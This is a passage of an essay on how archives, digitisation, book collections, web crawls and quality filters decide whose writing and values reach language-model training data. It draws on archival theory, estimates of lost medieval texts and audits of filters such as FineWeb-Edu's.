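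Some rulers kept people from learning to write because of what they expected them to do with it. South Carolina made it an offence in 1740 to teach enslaved people to write, but did not ban teaching them to read until 1834. Historians' estimates of how many enslaved Americans could read by 1860 mostly fall between 5% and 10%, and fewer could write. In England, an opponent of an 1807 bill for elementary schools warned that education would make the labouring poor "insolent to their superiors". People were excluded by race and class, partly because those in power expected them to disagree, so there is reason to doubt that their values matched those of the people who wrote.

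About two fifths of the roughly 7,000 living languages have no established writing system, and many of the rest have produced little beyond schoolbooks and scripture. Reweighting existing texts cannot represent a community that has left none. Some of its members may write in a second language, but they are usually the ones who went to school in it. Oral cultures deliberately preserve values in proverbs, songs and recited law, but performers choose what to pass on, and a performance enters the written record only when somebody decides to write it down.

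### Speaking through someone else's pen

People who could not write appear in the record, usually because someone with power over them or a use for them kept a note. Heller explains in *From Memory to Written Record, England 1066-1307, by M.T. Clanchy* that by 1307 English serfs were using charters to transfer property to one another, and that manorial rolls recorded their rights and obligations. Clerks wrote these documents, which, like the widow's letter about her cow and her piano, record a choice but rarely the reason for it.

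Court records contain more speech. A woman who signed her witness statement with a mark counts as illiterate by Cressy's measure, but the statement preserves her testimony in a clerk's handwriting. *The Experience of Work in Early Modern England IV* (Hailwood, 2019) is part of a project that uses these statements to reconstruct everyday working life between 1500 and 1700. The statements are probably most reliable on matters the court did not care about. A witness to a theft who mentions that she was milking at the time has little reason to lie about the milking. Her opinion of the accused is less reliable, and anything the clerk left out as irrelevant is lost. Such statements can show how people divided up their work and their days, which is some evidence of what they cared about, but they seldom show what people thought of that division.

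Petitions come closer to stating a preference. Widow Piper marked a petition with a cross, which shows that she wanted Robert Dowse to have his alehouse, or was at least willing to let the magistrates think so. Somebody else chose the words, and her neighbours may have pressured her to sign.

Missionaries' questions can distort the record. In sixteenth-century Mexico, the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún worked with Nahua elders and scholars on a vast account of their society, written in both Nahuatl and Spanish. It preserves speeches in which parents tell their children how to live, which are very direct evidence of values. But Sahagún wanted to help priests recognise and root out the old religion, and his informants were mostly high-ranking men speaking to a representative of their conquerors.

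The interviewer's effect on testimony is clearest when two interviewers speak to the same person. In the 1930s the Federal Writers' Project, a US government programme, interviewed more than 2,000 people who had been enslaved. Most of the interviewers were white. In Charleston, a white interviewer, Jessie Butler, and a Black interviewer, Augustus Ladson, separately interviewed a woman whose name appears as Susan Hamlin in one transcript and Susan Hamilton in the other. She told Butler that her former owner was a good man, but she described to Ladson whippings and mothers crying for children whom their owners had sold.

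Historians can compare the two accounts because the project recorded who conducted each interview. Giving more weight to formerly enslaved people in a corpus would increase the influence of both transcripts equally. If a preference learner's data included only the first transcript, without the interviewer's name, nothing in the data would indicate that its fluent statement of affection for a slaveholder might be unreliable.

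## What archives kept and lost

Both Charleston transcripts survive because a government project collected and filed them. Most documents were not collected this way, and archivists call the resulting gaps archival silences. The Society of American Archivists defines an archival silence as a gap in the historical record caused by the absence or distortion of documentation, whether intentional or not. The term therefore covers misleading testimony as well as people missing from the record.

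The anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot did much to develop the idea, although he never used the exact phrase. Trouillot, in *Silencing the Past* (1995), identified four moments at which silences enter history:

1. **Making sources.** Somebody records an event, or nobody does.
2. **Making archives.** Somebody gathers some of the records and keeps them.
3. **Making narratives.** A historian picks out part of what the archives hold.
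4. **Making history.** People decide, looking back, which narratives matter.

A developer who assembles a training set is, in effect, making an archive out of what earlier archivists, publishers and librarians left.

Trouillot's best-known case is the Haitian Revolution. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began a revolt that ended in 1804 with an independent state. Trouillot argued that the revolution was unthinkable to Western observers even as it happened, so the sources already treated it as insignificant. In his chapter on how Western historians passed over it, he sets their work beside the assumptions of the time and presents no new facts.

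Trouillot needed a different method for a formerly enslaved man who became a colonel in the revolution and whom later historians forgot. The evidence about the colonel was thin, but it was already in the documents, and Trouillot only had to rearrange it. A machine that read the same documents carefully might recover his story too. It would have more trouble with the revolution as a whole. If nearly everyone who wrote about the revolt thought enslaved people could not plan their own freedom, more of their writing would only make the mistake look better supported.

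### Appraisal and provenance

Appraisal is an archivist's decision about what to keep. Archivists look for records of "enduring value" (Rodriguez Thierstein, *Preserving the Past, Generating the Future*). *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) describes how the Hoover archives at Stanford do this. A mission statement sets the subjects to collect, and a collection policy specifies where to look. Archivists then judge each group of documents for rarity, authenticity and value to future generations. Finally, processors go through the folders and may discard items that are private or irrelevant.

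Archivists have to predict what future generations will value, and they can get it wrong. The state archive in Bern has a collection called "Useless Papers", which the historian Arnold Esch describes in a lecture in Monumenta Germaniae Historica's *Quelleneditionen und kein Ende?* (1999). It contains letters, interrogation records, accounts, and the answers that Bern's subject districts gave when the government asked for their opinions on domestic and foreign policy, which were the nearest thing Bern had to an opinion poll. Officials had picked out the papers in this collection for disposal, but they took so long to discard them that a later generation of historians declared them worth keeping.

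Jo and Gebru note that archives mainly kept records of governments and elites until the rise of social history in the 1960s, when they began to collect records of other people's lives in earnest.

Provenance is the record of who made a document, why, and who has kept it since. Archivists in France and the Netherlands made it the basis of their work in the nineteenth century. They keep each creator's papers together, apart from anyone else's, and in the order the creator left them. If a midwife's letter praising an old people's home is in a council's payroll file, a reader can see that the council was paying her. The same letter would look like sincere praise in a folder labelled "Old age, opinions on".

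More recent archival theory covers a document's wider circumstances. In 1802 and 1803, a Canadian fur trader named Johann Steinbruck kept a journal on birchbark. The older approach would record Steinbruck and his employer, the North West Company. A fuller account would add that Aboriginal communities already wrote on birchbark, that Steinbruck had married an Aboriginal woman, that a family kept the journal, and that editors and translators turned it into a coffee-table book in 1999. Any of these people may have affected what a modern reader finds in the journal.

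### Loss by accident and loss by power

Esch separates two causes of loss. War, fire and flood destroy documents by accident. Documents also have unequal chances of survival from the start, because people look after some and throw others away. Esch argues that these unequal chances cause more of the losses than accidents do, although historians like to blame accidents for most of them.

Meng's formula shows why the distinction matters. An accident that has nothing to do with what documents express makes the record smaller, but on average it leaves the proportions alone, because ρ stays near zero. Unequal chances change the proportions. (A single fire can still do great harm if it burns the only archive in a region.)

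About 4,000 charters survive from twelfth-century Lucca, in Italy. For a German town of the same period, even four would be a good number. Esch estimates from the output of a typical notary and the likely number of notaries that Lucca produced about 20,000 documents a year, so roughly one in 500 survives. Practically all of the survivors concern the sale or lease of land, because owners needed them to prove their title. People threw away contracts for trade and crafts once the business was finished. The surviving charters therefore give the false impression that people in this rich commercial city dealt only in land.

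Power partly explains which records survived. Landowners and churches had lasting property to defend and somewhere to store the proof. *Early Medieval Charters*, from Charlemagne's Europe, reports that about 4,500 charters survive from Charlemagne's reign. About 180 are the king's own, and churches and monasteries kept virtually all the rest. The merchants of Lucca had no reason to keep a contract after the last payment, so contracts were lost without anyone setting out to erase them. People also destroyed records deliberately, as when Gestapo officers burned their files at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution.

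Esch writes in *Deutsche im Rom der Renaissance* that people below a certain social level could leave a trace only if they appeared in a register of punishments or alms, gave evidence under interrogation, or needed a notary. German bakers in fifteenth-century Rome needed notaries. One baker hired a muleteer to carry his wife and daughter over the Alps to Basel. Another set aside 20 ducats for each of his brothers, Hans and Tilmann, if they came to Rome for the jubilee of 1475. These records are good evidence of what the two men cared about, since they were paying for it, but they would omit a baker who loved his brothers and had no money to leave them.

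Esch concludes that things are more likely to enter the record and stay there if they are expensive, unusual, disputed or disastrous. To illustrate accidental survival, he suggests trying to describe the present from the backs of old newspaper cuttings. He intends the exercise to be hopeless, but the backs would represent a newspaper's usual content better than the fronts, because nobody chose what was on the backs.

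### Counting lost stories

Historians can rarely do what Esch did for Lucca and compare what survives with what once existed. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimates the loss using only what survives. It covers medieval heroic and chivalric fiction, such as the romances about King Arthur, in six languages, and counts 799 works surviving in 3,648 handwritten copies.

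The method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. Here a work is a species and each surviving copy is a sighting. If many works survive in only one copy and few in two, a lot of works came close to vanishing, and others probably did vanish. The Chao1 estimator, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, turns this into a number:

original works ≈ observed works + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

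Here f₁ is the number of works that survive in exactly one copy and f₂ the number that survive in exactly two. Suppose 100 works survive, 40 of them in one copy and 20 in two. Then 40² is 1,600, and dividing by 2 × 20 gives 40 lost works, so there were about 140 originally. (The full formula includes a small correction that hardly matters in large samples.)

A simple case shows where the formula comes from.

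1. Suppose N works once existed, and each had the same expected number of surviving copies, λ. If copies survive independently and each has a small chance, the number per work follows a Poisson distribution.
2. The expected number of works with no surviving copy is N × e^(−λ). With one copy it is N × λ × e^(−λ), and with two it is N × (λ²/2) × e^(−λ).
3. Squaring the one-copy figure and dividing by twice the two-copy figure leaves N × e^(−λ), which is the expected number of lost works.

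Real works did not all have the same chance of surviving. When the chances vary, the expected number of lost works is at least as large as the formula's estimate, so Chao1 gives a lower bound. The estimate is close to the true number if the lost works were, on average, about as likely to survive as those that now exist in one copy.

Across all six languages, f₁ was 326 and f₂ was 143. That implies about 1,170 original works, of which 68% survive (confidence interval 63% to 74%). An extension of the method puts the original number of copies at about 40,600, of which 9% survive. Historians who looked for the books listed in medieval library catalogues had found a similar survival rate, about 7% for ordinary manuscripts.

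| Language | Surviving works | In one copy | In two copies | Works surviving | Copies surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 39% | 5% |
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49% | 8% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 54% | 5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77% | 17% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79% | 15% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81% | 19% |

French works survive in an average of 6.6 copies each and Irish works in 2.4, yet a smaller share of the French works survives. Kestemont and colleagues attribute some of the difference to how evenly scribes spread their copying across works. French scribes made very many copies of a few favourites and very few of everything else, so the rarer works were easily lost. Irish and Icelandic copies were spread more evenly. The team suggests that isolated islands may preserve stories better, as they sometimes preserve species, but Scientific American's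 *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?* points out that German literature did just as well on the mainland. The English figure needs care because it leaves out the romances that people in medieval England wrote in French.

Popularity had a large effect on survival. If each copy had an independent 9% chance of surviving, a story with one copy had a 9% chance of reaching us, a story with ten had a 61% chance, and a story with thirty had a 94% chance. Copying a book by hand was expensive, so the surviving stories lean towards the tastes of people who could pay for copies.

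Chao1 cannot recover the content of the lost stories, because the formula doesn't use content. The 40 missing works in the example could all have praised knights or all have mocked them, and the estimate would still be 40. But Chao1 does provide an estimate of the surviving fraction, which Manski's worst-case bounds require. If three quarters of the surviving stories praise loyalty to a lord, the share among the original stories could be anywhere from 51% to 83% across all six languages, and from 29% to 90% for English alone. Since Chao1 may understate the loss, the true ranges may be wider. They also apply only to stories that somebody wrote down, because a tale that people only told aloud has no copies to count.

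### Digitisation selects again

A document that survives on paper must be scanned before a machine can learn from it, and every scanning project, including Google Books, selects what to scan. Chronicling America, a free database of historic American newspapers from the Library of Congress and the National Endowment for the Humanities, is unusually well documented. In 2020 Benjamin Lee ran its 16.3 million pages through a program that finds photographs, maps, cartoons and headlines, and released the results as the Newspaper Navigator dataset. *Compounded Mediation* (Lee 2021) traces how pages reached the dataset.

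Almost all the newspapers in the database were scanned from microfilm. In most cases, librarians had chosen what to film decades before the digitisation programme began in 2004, and they often threw the paper copies away afterwards. State institutions now choose which titles to scan, but mostly from the films they already have in good condition. Lee traces the scarcity of Black newspapers in the database to the librarians' early choices about what to film.

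By August 2024 Chronicling America held about 22 million pages. *The Representational Database* (Henry, 2024) reports that 332,551 of them, or about 1.5%, came from African American newspapers. That share is hard to judge without knowing how many pages Black publishers printed, but the collection lacks the *Chicago Defender* and the *Pittsburgh Courier*, which were among the most widely read and influential Black newspapers of the twentieth century. The *Defender* urged Black southerners to move north, and the *Courier* campaigned in the Second World War for victory over racism at home as well as over the enemy abroad.

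Henry explains that in 2007 the programme's rules excluded any newspaper that had already been digitised, and full scans of both papers are available only in a subscription database. The programme relaxed the rule from 2009 onwards, but contracts between libraries and database companies still keep some titles out. The papers' importance may even have contributed to their exclusion, if it made them attractive to a commercial publisher. Few readers can get past the paywalls, and web crawlers have no subscriptions. Remote Archives' *Digitization and Racialized Expropriation* quotes the literary scholar Benjamin Fagan, who found that even fairly well-funded public universities subscribe to one database of Black newspapers and very rarely to two.

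Pages that every selector decided to keep can still lose information when they are copied and processed. Lee followed four pages from Black newspapers of 1910, each with the same photograph of W. E. B. Du Bois and the news that he would edit a new magazine, *The Crisis*. Microfilming had darkened his face in all four, and in the *Iowa State Bystander* he was a silhouette. The software that turns scans into text made at least one mistake in every caption, so an exact search of the raw text for "W. E. B. Du Bois" would have missed all four. Lee's own program then cut the photographs out of their pages. In the *Bystander* and *The Broad Ax*, this separated Du Bois's photograph from a report, printed with the article, about Black women in Boston organising against lynching, which an archivist would call a loss of context.

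### What machine learning could take from archives

Jo and Gebru want machine learning to treat data collection as a profession, as archivists do. They call the usual practice of gathering whatever is available "laissez-faire" and propose a more "interventionist" approach. Developers would write a mission statement before collecting anything, record what they add and remove, and employ full-time curators bound by a code of ethics. Institutions would share the costs through consortia. Communities would contribute and describe their own material, and could restrict access to it.

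Jo and Gebru's test case is WebText, the training set for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. OpenAI collected about 8 million documents by following links from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. Reddit users' votes therefore determined which documents were included, and its American users were disproportionately young, male and urban. Jo and Gebru propose a companion dataset of English from Americans who seldom write online, including older people, rural people and immigrants. Collectors would search community archives, record oral histories and send recording kits to places with little internet access.

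This part of the proposal would do the most to include people missing from the record, but it works only for people who are alive or whose words someone has already saved. It would also bring back the problems that interviewers caused in Charleston.

Jo and Gebru acknowledge that appraising training data would be expensive and would give curators a good deal of power. At one minute per document, appraising WebText would take one person about 67 working years, and later training sets are far larger. But archivists usually judge whole collections before individual papers, and developers could do the same with websites and publishers.

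Some archival scholars have replied that lessons from archives should begin with provenance, which Jo and Gebru mention only as one of several things to check. Machine learning researchers tend to use the word to mean a dataset's source, its authenticity and who holds the rights. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) calls for better tools to trace and understand training data, partly because developers cannot reliably remove data from a trained model. An archivist would also ask why a document exists and who had power over the person speaking in it. Both Charleston transcripts could pass a check of source and copyright that ignored who asked the questions.

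The same critics doubt that standard forms will be enough. A single "creator" box doesn't suit a witness statement that a court required, a clerk wrote and a woman signed with a mark. Somebody has to interpret such a document, and developers would have to pay for that time. University of Pittsburgh's *New Open-Access Article* (2026) describes work by Frances Corry, who argues that archives could in turn learn from the documentation that AI researchers now write for their datasets.

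Other archivists want to settle the terms before any training begins. *Memory Without Origin* argues that without such terms, knowledge from archives will circulate with no traceable source. The University of Virginia Library's *Protecting what remains* introduces a protocol that limits AI's use of archives, out of concern that archives will "lose provenance and then lose trust". These worries are reasonable, and some communities have their own reasons for refusing to be recorded. But if careful archives withhold their collections while the open web stays available, the next training set will contain even less from people who appear only in archives.

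## What large text collections contain

Linguists had to decide what a text collection should represent long before AI developers did. Biber (1993), in *Representativeness in corpus design*, treated a corpus as a sample from a target population and called it representative if it covered the full range of variation in that population. He recommended defining the population, collecting a pilot corpus, measuring how its language varies, using the results to decide what to collect next, and then repeating the cycle.

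Covering the range of language is a different goal from getting the proportions right. Biber guessed that a corpus matching the proportions in which people produce language would be about 90% conversation, making it nearly useless for studying anything else. A linguist can include a disproportionate number of sermons as long as there is enough of everything else. Someone estimating how many people hold a value also needs the right proportions, or at least to know how the collection distorts them. Covering the range does help with overlap, because an analyst can only reweight groups that have left some text.

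Many text collections are poorly documented. *Recent trends in corpus design and reporting*, a review of the field, found that corpus makers often don't report how they sampled the texts or how many they included, even for new corpora.

### Counting books and counting readers

A corpus can represent what people write or what they read. HathiTrust, a digital library that draws mostly on American academic libraries, has more than twenty editions of George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. A researcher studying what authors wrote would count the novel once, but one studying what people read might count every edition, since publishers rarely reprint books that nobody buys.

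Google Books contains roughly one copy of each book, though new editions let some books in more than once. A bestseller therefore counts for about as much as a book that sold forty copies. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2017), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, compare the collection to a library where every book has equal importance. For example, "Frodo" first appears in the English fiction data in the mid-1950s and then declines, apart from a few spikes, but this pattern is poor evidence of how many people were reading *The Lord of the Rings*.

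Counting titles favours prolific authors, and counting sales or reprints favours people who buy a lot of books, so neither method gives each person equal weight. *MajinBook* (Mazières and Poibeau, 2025) offers a measure of readership for more than 539,000 English-language books by linking them to ratings on Goodreads, a social network for readers. But Goodreads members are predominantly white, female and American, and the site only opened in 2006, so its ratings of a Victorian novel reflect the tastes of a particular group of modern readers rather than those of the Victorians.

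### The changing mix in Google Books

Researchers have used Google Books to track individualism, attitudes to gender and other cultural changes over two centuries, usually by counting words. This works only if the collection contains a similar mix of books throughout. Pechenick and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing the vocabulary of different decades, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

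JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ × (H(P) + H(Q))

Here P and Q are the word frequencies in two decades, M is their average, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next word is. The result is 0 if the two decades use words identically and 1 if they have no words in common. If all words were equally common and new ones replaced a twentieth of them, the result would be 0.05. Each word's contribution to the total can also be calculated separately, so the researchers could list the words that changed the most.

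Many of the largest changes were in mentions of years, which Pechenick and colleagues attribute to citations in scientific texts. Scientific and medical publications made up a growing share of the collection throughout the twentieth century, and in the 1960s the capitalised "Figure", as in "Figure 3", became more common than "figure". Of the four English datasets they examined, only the second version of the fiction set was largely free of this problem.

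A change in the mix of books in a collection could mislead someone studying values. Suppose "duty" appears 100 times per million words in general books and 10 times in scientific ones, and neither rate changes. If science grows from 10% to 40% of the collection over a century, the overall rate falls from 91 to 64 per million. A chart of the overall rate would show "duty" declining by about 30%, entirely because the collection contains more science.

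A 2021 dispute in the journal *PNAS* was about this kind of error. In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) searched more than 14 million books for phrases that express the kind of distorted thinking associated with depression, such as treating something as completely bad. They found that these phrases had surged since the 1980s, to levels above those of the Great Depression and both world wars.

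The historian Benjamin Schmidt objected on Twitter that the whole result "is explained by Google ingesting different books" (quoted in Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams*). Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) made the argument formally in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*. They pointed to a growing share of fiction since 2000 and showed that the words that had become more common tended to be those used more in fiction.

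The original team replied in *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language* (2021). They agreed that the phrases were about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall, but calculated that the growth of fiction would have raised the phrases' frequency by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, far less than the rise they had found. When they subtracted Google's fiction data from the English total, the surge hardly changed. They had also compared the phrases with a baseline of randomly chosen phrases, whose frequency stayed flat.

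The reply makes it unlikely that fiction alone explains the surge. But random phrases are a weak check on composition, because they would stay flat even if the collection shifted towards books that often use "completely" and "bad". Removing the fiction would also miss a change within non-fiction, such as from engineering manuals to self-help. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because the public datasets that Pechenick and colleagues studied leave out authors and titles for copyright reasons, and Schmidt complained, in a post quoted by New Savanna (2021), that the 2020 version was "basically undocumented".

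### Trends that survive resampling

Researchers who know what a collection contains can test whether a result depends on its composition. In *NovelTM Datasets for English-Language Fiction, 1700-2009*, Underwood, Kimutis and Witte identified 210,305 volumes of fiction in HathiTrust and made seven overlapping lists from them. One contains every volume, another has one copy of each edition, and a third is meant to have one copy of each title, though *Middlemarch* appears twice because one edition had a subtitle. The other four are much smaller: a random sample of titles, a sample weighted towards reprinted books, a sample with equal numbers of male and female authors, and the most frequently reprinted titles.

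They used the lists to check an earlier finding that concrete words such as "hard" became more common in British novels during the nineteenth century. In the random sample, the frequency of these words roughly doubled over the century, as it had in the original study. The trend was almost the same in the gender-balanced sample and among the most reprinted books, although the reprinted books were often slightly ahead. It also made little difference whether the researchers removed the poetry, children's books and stray non-fiction that their software had mistaken for novels for adults. (One of the strays was a geometry textbook.)

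The long decline in women's share of fiction also appeared in both the random sample and the one weighted towards reprints. Differences between countries were less certain. Women seemed to write unusually few novels in the United States before the Civil War and in Edwardian Britain, but the samples were so small that most of the gaps could be due to chance.

Underwood and colleagues describe this kind of comparison as a guard against Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in a whole population disappears or reverses within each of its parts. The imaginary decline of "duty" is an example, because it would disappear if a researcher charted science and general books separately.

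All seven lists draw on the same library collections, so none of them can show what those collections lack. HathiTrust has a little over half of the nineteenth-century fiction titles mentioned in *Publishers Weekly*, but less than a quarter of the twentieth-century ones. The lists leave out magazines, including the pulps, and cover popular and children's fiction less well. Rebalancing the library books would not show whether pulp heroes had different values from the heroes of literary fiction.

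Long-term trends are easier to estimate accurately than levels at a given time. Underwood and colleagues note that prominent and obscure writers can differ strikingly within a single decade, even when both change in the same direction over two centuries. A historian asking whether novels became more concrete can ignore that difference, but someone asking what share of people in 1880 admired obedience has to account for it.

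### Languages, blocked sites and machine-written pages

Book collections also differ greatly in their languages. Mazières and Poibeau compared HathiTrust and Goodreads with two large "shadow libraries", Library Genesis and Z-Library. These distribute books without the publishers' permission, and AI companies have acknowledged using them. The table gives the percentage of items in each language.

| Language | HathiTrust | Shadow-library e-books | Shadow-library PDFs | Goodreads editions |
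|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.0 | 47.9 | 86.0 | 75.4 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Chinese | 3.3 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Dutch | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Hindi | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Bengali | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Bengali has roughly ten times as many speakers as Dutch but fewer books in all four collections. The mix of languages also depends on file format. A developer who took only the PDFs from the shadow libraries would get a collection with a far larger share of English than one who took only the e-books.

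For web text, most developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of pages downloaded by a non-profit organisation. By the organisation's own count, English was the main language of 46% of the archive's documents in March 2023. German, Russian, Japanese, French, Spanish and Chinese each accounted for less than 6%, and Hindi for about 0.2%. A few sites can also dominate a web collection. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1% of the web domains in OpenWebText, a public imitation of the Reddit-based training set for GPT-2, supply 75% of the documents. The five largest sources are the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and Reuters.

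Many web pages come from organisations rather than individuals. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million English-language websites from Common Crawl that had a page describing their creators. About three quarters belonged to organisations. When a company states its values on its site, that is evidence of what it thinks customers like to read. The people behind the other quarter most often had jobs in the arts, design, media and entertainment.

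Some owners try to keep their sites out of these collections by putting instructions to crawlers in a file called robots.txt or by forbidding crawling in their terms of service, though a crawler can ignore both. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit of 14,000 web domains by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined C4, a widely used training set that Google made from Common Crawl in 2019. Within a year, sites had fully restricted about 5% of C4's text, but 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4's text. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Because blocking removes well-kept sites faster than neglected ones, newer crawls may have a different slant from older ones even if people's writing hasn't changed.

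Large text collections now include machine-written text. The marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and estimated in 2025 that machines were writing about half of new articles by November 2024. The share then levelled off. Detectors make mistakes, and the sample excludes sites that block Common Crawl, so the true share may be lower. Machine-written pages make the record larger without adding any people to it. Any values they express come from the earlier text a model learned from or from what the prompt's writer requested.

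### How a quality filter works

Much of a raw crawl is menus, spam, pornography and privacy policies, so developers filter it. Some filters apply simple rules, for example discarding pages that are very short or repetitive. Others use a classifier, a program that learns to tell two kinds of text apart:

1. The developers choose a reference set of text that they consider good, such as Wikipedia, books or popular news articles.
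2. They take a random sample of ordinary crawled pages as the contrast.
3. They train the classifier to tell which of the two a document came from.
4. The classifier scores every page in the crawl by how likely it is to have come from the reference set.
5. The developers keep the highest-scoring pages, or give them a higher chance of selection.

Many people assume that such a filter keeps the pages most like the reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show why this is wrong. If the classifier works perfectly and trains on equal numbers of documents from each set, a page x gets the score:

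s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref(x) is the probability of such a page in the reference set and p_web(x) is its probability in the ordinary crawl. A kind of page that makes up 10% of both gets a score of 0.5. Another kind that makes up 1% of the reference set but only 0.01% of the crawl gets 0.99. The filter ranks the second kind far higher, although the first is ten times as common in the text that the developers called good, because being common in the crawl lowers a page's score.

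Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by training language models on progressively stricter selections. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, which explains why developers keep doing it. But for most of the reference sets, the strictest filters made the models worse at predicting the reference text. When they divided one reference set into ten parts by score, the models kept improving on the highest-scoring part but became much worse on the lowest-scoring part, which most resembled the ordinary web.

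Web pages that resemble other web pages contain a lot of rubbish, so a filter that marks down common material is worthwhile for school science. It is less clearly worthwhile for learning values, because most people's ordinary opinions appear in ordinary pages, and the filter may discard them along with the spam. Nait Saada and colleagues did not test whether it does.

### Whose pages the filters kept

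Gururangan and colleagues studied whose writing such filters favour. Web pages rarely come with information about their authors, so they used American high school newspapers, which they could match to census data by location. They collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 from 1,410 schools, and scored them with a copy of the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter's reference set was Wikipedia, a collection of pirated books, and OpenWebText.

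Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. Taken individually, the effects were modest. With the other factors held constant, each of the following went with an increase of about one percentage point in a school's average score:

- an urban share of the county's population 14 points higher
- a share of adults with degrees 17 points higher
- home values twice as high
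- four times as many students

The effects add up, however. Under the team's equation, a school of 2,000 students in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 would score about 14 points higher than a school of 250 in a wholly rural county where the figures are 15% and $100,000. All the factors together still explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The newspapers were also not a random sample, since they all used the same website template.

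Subject matter had a larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added nine points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five. This penalty is a problem for learning about values, because most people begin with "I" when they say what matters to them.

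The filter's scores also matched other measures of quality poorly. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores for reliable and unreliable news outlets. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the correlation between its scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 69 points higher than essays about whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience.

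*AboutMe* extended the audit from schoolchildren to website owners and from one filter to ten. The researchers paired each site's description of its creators with another random page from the same site, then ran the filters on those pages. Six filters were designed to assess quality and four to identify English. To compare the filters that give scores, the researchers examined whose pages a developer would remove by discarding roughly the lowest-scoring tenth, and whose they would keep by retaining only the top tenth.

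Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under the GPT-3 filter would remove 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% of those from estate agents' sites. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth would retain 38% of the pages from news correspondents' sites. A filter that used only Wikipedia as its reference set would discard 20% of the pages from people who called themselves "momma" and 19% from those who used "mama", about twice the average. But a popular English detector put 29% of the pages from self-described "mummies" in its top tenth. Filters differ so much that any general claim about whom "filtering" excludes is probably wrong for some of them.

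Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations', though they had expected polished corporate text to do better. One set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored lower on the quality classifiers, but the relationship was small. A country's scores were not significantly linked to its economic output.

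Geography mattered most for the English detectors. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as a page associated with Northern Europe. It removed some East Asian pages because they mixed English with another language, and others because it misclassified the names of people, places and products. A Taipei shopkeeper's English page that also contained some Chinese could therefore be left out of an English training set. Part of the gap came from subject matter, since many of the East Asian sites sold equipment, but Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers allowed for topic and length.

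These audits mostly describe past practice. Many of the filters they tested date from 2019 to 2023, and the companies with the strongest models publish little about the filters they use now. Lucy and colleagues also tested each filter separately, whereas developers apply several in a row. The combined effect could be larger than that of any one filter, or the effects could partly cancel out, as the mothers' pages suggest.

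### Filters for "educational" text

Newer filters often use a language model to define quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used public training set, the developers had one of Meta's Llama models rate sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict those ratings and ran it on the whole crawl. Pages usually need a score of at least 3 to be kept.

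Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether these scores depend on content or style. They took 100,000 web documents and told a language model to rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten |
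|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nvidia, trained on Mixtral's ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nvidia, trained on Nemotron's ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 |

Between 5% and just over 7% of the documents, depending on the classifier, originally scored 2 or less but passed the threshold after the rewrite. With the FineWeb-Edu classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. Some of the increase may reflect real improvement, since a rewrite can make a muddled page clearer. The model may also have added or lost information despite its instructions, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz accept that their figures are approximate.

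The researchers traced part of the problem to the language model that gave the original ratings. Three people rated each of 100 documents using the same instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked the documents whose scores changed the most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

Filters that favor educational text may exclude evidence about people's values. A widow's letter that begins "I have sold the cow and kept the piano" would probably score lower than one that begins "The sale of livestock by widows was a common response to financial hardship." The second sentence is more educational by most definitions, but it leaves out her choice to keep the piano over the cow.

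### From inclusion to influence

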